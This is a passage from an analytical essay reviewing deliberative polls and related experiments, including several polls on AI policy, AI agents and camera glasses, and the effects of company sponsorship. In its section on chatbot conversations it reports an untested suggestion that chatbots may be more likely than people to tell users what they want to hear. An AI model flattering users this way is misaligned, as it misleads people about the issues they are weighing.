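The second experiment was in Tanzania, which had recently discovered large reserves of natural gas. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed a national sample of 2,000 adults. One group watched a documentary about gas policy. Another group watched it and then spent two days in small-group discussions and question sessions with experts. Both groups learned about the same amount, but only the people who deliberated measurably changed their opinions. For example,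 their support for handing out the gas revenue as cash fell sharply, and their support for independent oversight of the money rose. Deliberation did not weaken the public's strong preference for spending the money rather than saving it.

So learning facts is not always enough to change an opinion, and a sponsor should not assume that a briefing can replace the whole event. But the experiment doesn't show that informed surveys fail, because it used a documentary, while an informed survey makes people rate arguments on both sides. Participants in both experiments also questioned experts, so we can't tell from the results how much they gained from the experts and how much from one another.

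### Stability and constraint

Converse looked for stability over time and constraint between positions as signs of a real opinion. The New Haven and Tanzanian experiments show that deliberation can change opinions, but not that the new opinions are more stable than the old ones.

Goyal and colleagues come closer to measuring stability. They ranked people by how favorable their answers were and compared the rankings in the two surveys, using a correlation that is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. On a typical question in the 2023 poll, the correlation was only 0.385 in the control group. This means that if one person was more favorable than another in the first survey, that person was also more favorable in the second about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Many of the original answers must have been unsettled or badly measured.

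Among participants the correlation was lower still, at 0.327. Goyal and colleagues think this is because participants reconsidered their views, which is plausible, but more random answering would also lower the correlation. The share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2 to 5.9 percent among participants and stayed at about 8 percent in the control group. Some participants may have formed an opinion during the event, or may only have felt that they should have one.

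A direct test would be to interview both groups again some weeks after the event and compare how often people repeated their latest answers. Fishkin and colleagues went back to the climate participants a year later, but mainly to study their voting preferences. Participants who considered climate important to their vote were more likely to want a Democratic Congress, but this link was almost absent in the control group. For crime, which nobody had discussed, the link was similar in both groups.

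This is better evidence of constraint than of stability, since it concerns how well people's priorities fit their choice of party. But people rated the importance of climate after the event, and the event may have changed who rated it highly, so the high raters in the two groups may not be comparable.

Fishkin and Luskin report that people's values and factual beliefs tend to predict their policy positions better after deliberation than before. Converse mostly measured constraint between one policy position and another, but a position that follows from a person's values is at least as good a sign of a real opinion. After deliberation, people also tend to agree more about how the options relate to one another. Suppose the options for AI companies run from no rules through voluntary standards and licences to a ban. A person's preferences are "single-peaked" along this line if they have a favorite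 and like the other options less the further they lie from it. Deliberation made more people's preferences single-peaked along a common line, especially on issues that had received little attention, and mostly among the participants who ended up best informed.

Deliberation probably makes opinions more coherent, but the evidence that it makes them more stable is still weak. Fishkin is an author of nearly all the studies behind this judgement, so tests by researchers with no stake in the method would be valuable.

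### Group pressure and fixed options

Opinions could also become more coherent because participants give in to the group. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for signs of this in 21 deliberative polls with 372 small groups. Counting each issue in each group separately gave them 2,601 cases.

Members' views moved closer together in about 60 percent of cases, but usually by very little. Judging by Meta's control groups, some of this convergence may come from answering the survey twice. The group's average moved toward the nearer extreme in only 45 percent of cases, so groups moderated slightly more often than they polarized. The average moved toward the initial views of men, or of richer or better-educated members, in 45 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the measure. Individual opinions changed by an average of about a fifth of the length of the scale, so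 these weak group-level patterns do not mean that people ignored the discussion.

Luskin and colleagues attribute these results to using mixed groups, keeping the final survey private and not requiring agreement. Organizers who add a show of hands or ask each group for a joint statement cannot count on the same results.

The private survey limits participants to the questions that the organizers wrote. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) object in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a deliberative poll collects reflective opinions on a restricted set of options, whereas most policy problems are open-ended. An advisory committee can widen the list of options and participants can raise other ideas with the experts, but nobody can vote for a proposal that is missing from the survey. The objection is correct and matters most early in a debate, when nobody yet knows what the serious options are.

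Members of a citizens' assembly, by contrast, normally work out recommendations together and then vote on them. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends in 2026 considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations "with strong consensus", according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The county got a detailed list of proposals, which a questionnaire could not have produced.

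But an assembly of this size is a poor way to estimate what percentage of residents would agree. Even a random sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 points either way on an evenly split question, and working toward agreement makes members' votes less independent. A sponsor with enough money could use an assembly to develop proposals and a deliberative poll to measure support for them.

### Why a chatbot conversation is not a substitute

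A conversation with a chatbot costs far less than either. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether such conversations move opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls. They took 65 proposals from four earlier polls, including Meta's poll on chatbots, and recruited 4,088 Americans online. Most participants discussed one group of proposals with one of six AI models for about ten minutes. The rest, a control group, talked to a chatbot about travel.

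Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after the chatbot conversations. People who talked with a chatbot about travel showed no such pattern, so the content of the conversation mattered. Hewitt and colleagues see this as a sign that the models' influence is broadly desirable, but they warn developers against training models to match the deliberative polls' results.

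Similar average shifts can hide different changes in individuals, just as steady totals can in an ordinary poll. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by an average of 0.31 points in the original polls but did not shrink after the chatbot conversations. The spread of opinion narrowed in the polls and widened slightly after the conversations, although the widening was not clearly different from the control group's.

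Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than strangers with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this explanation. The comparison also covers only the direction of change, so a chatbot study could correctly predict that support for a licence will rise and still be wrong about whether a majority would end up in favor.

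## How to read the deliberative polls held on AI

Organizers have held at least seven deliberative polls on AI since 2022. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, took part in all of them.

| Date | Question | Sponsor | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June and September 2022 | Should Norway use AI in decisions on refugees, sick leave and parole? | Research Council of Norway | 118 | 89 |
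| October 2023 | What principles should guide AI chatbots? | Meta | 1,545 (Brazil, Germany, Spain, US) | 1,108 |
| March 2024 | How should large platforms use AI against false information? | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | 447 | not given |
| October 2024 | How proactive and personal should AI agents be? | Meta | 887 (India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey) | 1,033 |
| October 2025 | Should the law regulate automated decisions as Colorado's AI act proposed? | no outside sponsor named | 202 (US) and 52 (Colorado) | 273 and 67 |
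| November 2025 | How should AI agents be used? | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal | 503 (US, India) | not given |
| November 2025 | What should AI glasses record, and who should set the rules? | Meta | 319 (US) and about 250 (India) | size not given |

The polls from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. The Norwegian participants met shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and the 2023 forum dealt with chatbots that could do far less than today's. These polls are still useful for judging the method, and the Norwegian poll has the clearest comparison with a control group.

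### What the participants favored

The Norwegian poll asked about three decisions that officials now make: where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) found that participants became more supportive of using AI in all three. They also reported the averages for both groups on a scale from 1 (strongest opposition) to 7 (strongest support).

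| Use of AI | Participants | Control group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | +0.80 |
| Parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | +0.97 |

The control group hardly moved, so the event very probably caused the change. It is less certain that the event would have had the same effect on other Norwegians. The researchers drew 24,001 people at random and ended up with 207 in the two groups. They could check unusually well who these people were by using population registers. Sixty-one percent had higher education, against 36 percent of those who stayed away, and 81 percent had voted in the last national election, against 69 percent. Weighting the answers by age, gender and county made almost no difference, but it could not correct for education.

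The poll on Colorado's act is closest to current lawmaking. The act, passed in 2024, covered AI systems used for decisions in areas such as work, housing and health care. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), companies using such systems had to assess the risk of discrimination, notify people before a consequential decision and explain the decision afterward. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the topics and samples, but the results are in a separate report, so it doesn't show whether the public supports these duties.

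The small samples limit what the results can establish. If opinions moved as much as in the invented licence example, the margin of error on an estimated effect would be about 9 points either way for the country and 19 points for Colorado, so the Colorado sample could detect only very large shifts. Participants also discussed proposals from a version of the law that has since changed. Rice (2026) recounts in *SB 189* that legislators postponed the act until June 2026 and that its original sponsor then introduced a revision.

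The forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, produced plausible findings that are hard to use. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were more open to these uses if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

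Neither summary gives percentages, so a reader can't tell whether "more open" to medical agents means that 30 percent or 80 percent accepted them. A person who accepts an agent that must wait for approval also has not become more favorable to one that acts alone. Anyone who cites the forum in support of autonomous agents needs the exact proposals and the figures for each.

### When fewer people answer "don't know"

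The US report on the wearables forum, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, is detailed enough to examine closely. Participants rated several designs for glasses with a camera and an AI assistant. One design would work out what to record but ask the wearer's permission first. Support for it rose modestly, from 41.3 to 46.0 percent, but the other answers make this look less like a success for the idea.

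| | Support | In the middle | Oppose | Don't know | Support among people with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks permission, before | 41.3% | 14.4% | 29.4% | 14.9% | 48.5% |
| Asks permission, after | 46.0% | 16.7% | 32.9% | 4.4% | 48.1% |
| Always on, before | 18.2% | 13.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 21.0% |
| Always on, after | 16.0% | 7.4% | 72.7% | 3.9% | 16.6% |

The last column divides support by the share of people who gave any answer other than "don't know". For the glasses that ask permission, this is 41.3/85.1 (48.5%) before the event and 46.0/95.6 (48.1%) after it, so support among people with a view did not rise. Opposition also rose, and the average rating barely changed. The apparent gain in support came from fewer people answering "don't know".

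Always-on glasses, which would automatically choose when to record, are a different case because the balance of opinion on them really changed. Opposition rose by 18 points while "don't know" fell by only 9.4. Even if everyone who stopped saying "don't know" became an opponent, the other 8.6 points must have come from people who had supported the idea or been in the middle. The average rating also fell significantly, from 3.1 to 2.4.

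The drop in "don't know" answers, like the smaller one in the 2023 forum, may mean that people formed opinions, or only that they felt they should have them. Participants also had fresh arguments in mind. According to Zaller and Feldman, that is enough to produce an answer, but a month later participants might think of different arguments.

The totals can't show whether the people who gave up "don't know" had formed opinions or were answering at random. If nobody else changed their answer about the glasses that ask permission, these people added 4.7 points to support, 3.5 to opposition and 2.3 to the middle. That is roughly how everyone else had answered, as we would expect if these people had formed opinions of the usual kind. But it is also not far from what random answers would produce, and about 33 people are too few to tell the two apart.

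Later re-interviews would help, but none of the seven polls appears to have included them. The wearables survey contains a partial substitute, because participants rated the same designs a second time for a future, ten years away, in which AI glasses are common. In that version, support for glasses that ask permission fell from 46.9 to 40.5 percent, or from 53 to 43 percent of people with a view. The fall in the average rating was not quite statistically significant, but support for this design rose in one version of the question and fell in the other, so opinion on it was not settled. By contrast, opposition to always-on glasses ended at 73 percent in one version and 71 in the other, and support for glasses that record only on the wearer's command ended at 86 and 83 percent. A product team could rely on those two results much more safely than on the 46 percent support for glasses that ask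 permission.

Even for the firmest results, the report compares the control group with the participants only before the event, although the control group answered both surveys. Reassuringly, the groups differed then on only two of a few dozen proposals, about what chance would produce. The Norwegian control group's steady answers also make it unlikely that opposition to always-on glasses would have risen by 18 points without the event. But this is an inference from another country and another subject. Stanford could test it directly by publishing the control group's second set of answers.

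### What participants learned

If participants had come to understand the subject, their new answers would deserve more trust. The wearables survey tested this with five multiple-choice questions.

| Answered correctly | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| What a language model's "hallucinations" are | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
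| What data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

Participants mostly learned vocabulary. They improved most on the definition of frontier AI, the term for the most advanced systems, and hardly at all on what goes into a language model. The 13 percent is below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so either the question required several correct choices or one wrong answer was very attractive. It is more surprising that 40 percent still could not identify the correct description of an AI wearable after a weekend about them.

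These gaps don't prove that participants lacked real views on glasses, but questions about the proposals themselves would have been a better test. For instance, glasses that work out what to record before asking permission presumably have to analyze the scene all the time. If many of the 46 percent who supported them didn't realize that, they may have supported something close to the constant processing that most participants rejected.

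The Norwegian evidence on learning is weaker because participants rated their own knowledge, and people can feel better informed without being so. Participants' ratings of their knowledge of AI rose afterward by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, while the control group's ratings stayed the same.

### Does deliberation make people more positive about AI?

Stanford gives figures for ten national samples from Meta's forums of 2023 to 2025. In all ten, the share of participants who said AI had a positive effect on their lives was higher after deliberation than before. The gains ranged from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. In the United States, the share rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent in 2023 and from 38.2 to 47.2 percent in 2025.

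The two US polls suggest that enthusiasm declined between 2023 and 2025. It was 11.6 points lower in 2025 before deliberation and 7.2 points lower after. (The report's text gives the gap after deliberation as 9.7 points, which doesn't match its table, and attributes the 2025 figure to the forum on agents.) The 2025 participants ended up about where the 2023 participants had started. The forums covered different subjects, so this is only a rough measure of the trend.

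Several things could inflate the gains. The figures cover participants only. If "don't know" fell from about 10 to 3 percent on this question, as it did on many of the questions about glasses, the 9-point gain of 2025 would shrink to about 6 points among people with a view. The forums also seem to have led people to try chatbots. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5 to 71.3 percent between the two surveys. Some of them may have warmed to AI because they found a chatbot useful, which is a good reason but has little to do with the arguments they heard.

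The results also depend on who stayed for the weekend. In the United States, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,082 members of its opt-in panel, and 1,357 said they were interested in taking part. It assigned 968 of these to the forum and 389 to the control group. This is a sound starting point, because both groups consisted of people willing to deliberate. But only 393 of the 968 completed the forum and the final survey, while 238 of the 389 controls completed the final survey. If people who dislike AI were more likely to skip a weekend discussing it, those who remained could have been easier to win over. Chang and colleagues call the weighted results generalizable to each country's population, but weighting by age, gender and education cannot guarantee that.

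The Norwegian poll is the best evidence that the effect is real. It had a public funder, according to NORCE's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, and participants' support rose by between 0.8 and 1 point on a seven-point scale, while the control group's did not change. But its questions concerned particular uses of AI by a government that many Norwegians may trust, and people can support those uses without thinking that AI improves their own lives. Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that it is also unclear whether the effect differs between demographic groups.

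Participants came to view AI more positively without becoming more permissive about it. In the US wearables forum, the share who opposed having no rules for AI glasses in public rose from 47.9 to 64.5 percent, even as more people said AI was good for them. American participants in 2023 also became much more likely to agree that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data. A company that reports only the rise in positive views would leave out these other conclusions.

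### Company sponsorship and the use of results

Meta paid for several of these polls and sells chatbots and AI glasses, so readers have reason to ask how much influence it had. It chose the four countries for the 2023 poll, all of which have many Meta users. Its generative AI and governance teams also set the topics with Stanford, according to the news site Democracy Technologies, which sent an observer.

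Meta describes several safeguards: it looks for topics that are important, involve hard trade-offs and go beyond a single product; Stanford and other outside experts help develop the briefing materials; and Stanford publishes the results. For the forum on agents, the reviewers of the materials included the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and academics from two Indian institutions. They were not fully independent, since the Collective Intelligence Project had also advised the group of companies behind the forum (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*), and some reviewers later spoke on the expert panels.

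These safeguards seem to have worked reasonably well against slanted answers. Stanford published findings that would have been unwelcome to a maker of AI glasses, including the 73 percent opposition to always-on recording and the low US figures on AI's benefits. But 20 percent of the American participants in the wearables forum agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions, which is a warning sign. The observer in 2023 saw more ordinary problems, such as long silences while the speaking timer ran down and people who kept their cameras off and never spoke.

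The safeguards do much less about the choice of questions. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr 2024) examined projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Canning Malkin told Democracy Technologies that agenda-setting raises the question of who ultimately has power, and that governments limit how far a deliberation can go before anyone has selected the participants. The same applies to companies, as the wearables survey shows. Participants worried repeatedly about bystanders who had not agreed to be filmed, but the proposals were about what the wearer's glasses should do and who should decide how people use them. None would have banned the glasses from public places or given bystanders a right to refuse. The poll is therefore decent evidence of which recording mode Americans prefer, but poor evidence of how they would balance the interests of wearers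 and bystanders.

The safeguards also do not oblige Meta to act. In 2023 it had not agreed in advance how it would respond, and Democracy Technologies found some participants unsure why Meta was consulting them. Meta says that its forums inform products and policies over time and promises to publish updates. In its overview, it names only one product change, a speech-detection tool that helps to mute people in virtual worlds, and attributes it to the 2022 forum on the metaverse rather than to any forum on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a stricter standard from the theory of deliberative democracy, under which outcomes must be clearly traceable to the deliberation, and the AI forums do not yet meet that standard.

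Aviv Ovadya, who advocates this kind of deliberation and saw Meta's process from the inside, called it a valuable proof of concept in an article excerpted by The Living Library. But he wrote that the process would need to be more transparent and give participants more power to be truly democratic. His criticism applies to the forums as a way of governing AI, and they can still measure opinion on the questions put to participants, whatever Meta does with the answers.

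Government-sponsored polls have these difficulties too. Taiwan's poll recruited most of its participants by sending 200,000 text messages, which brought in 1,760 valid responses, fewer than one in a hundred. It asked whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them, but the summary of recommendations in Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* lists the case for each without reporting how opinion divided. The ministry took the participants' concerns to international AI companies within four weeks, which is more than Meta reports for its AI forums. It also presents a draft anti-fraud law, with a rule on labeling deepfakes in advertisements, as matching public expectations, but this does not show that the poll influenced the law. A sponsor that wants credit for listening should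 publish its plans before the event and then report which of them it changed.
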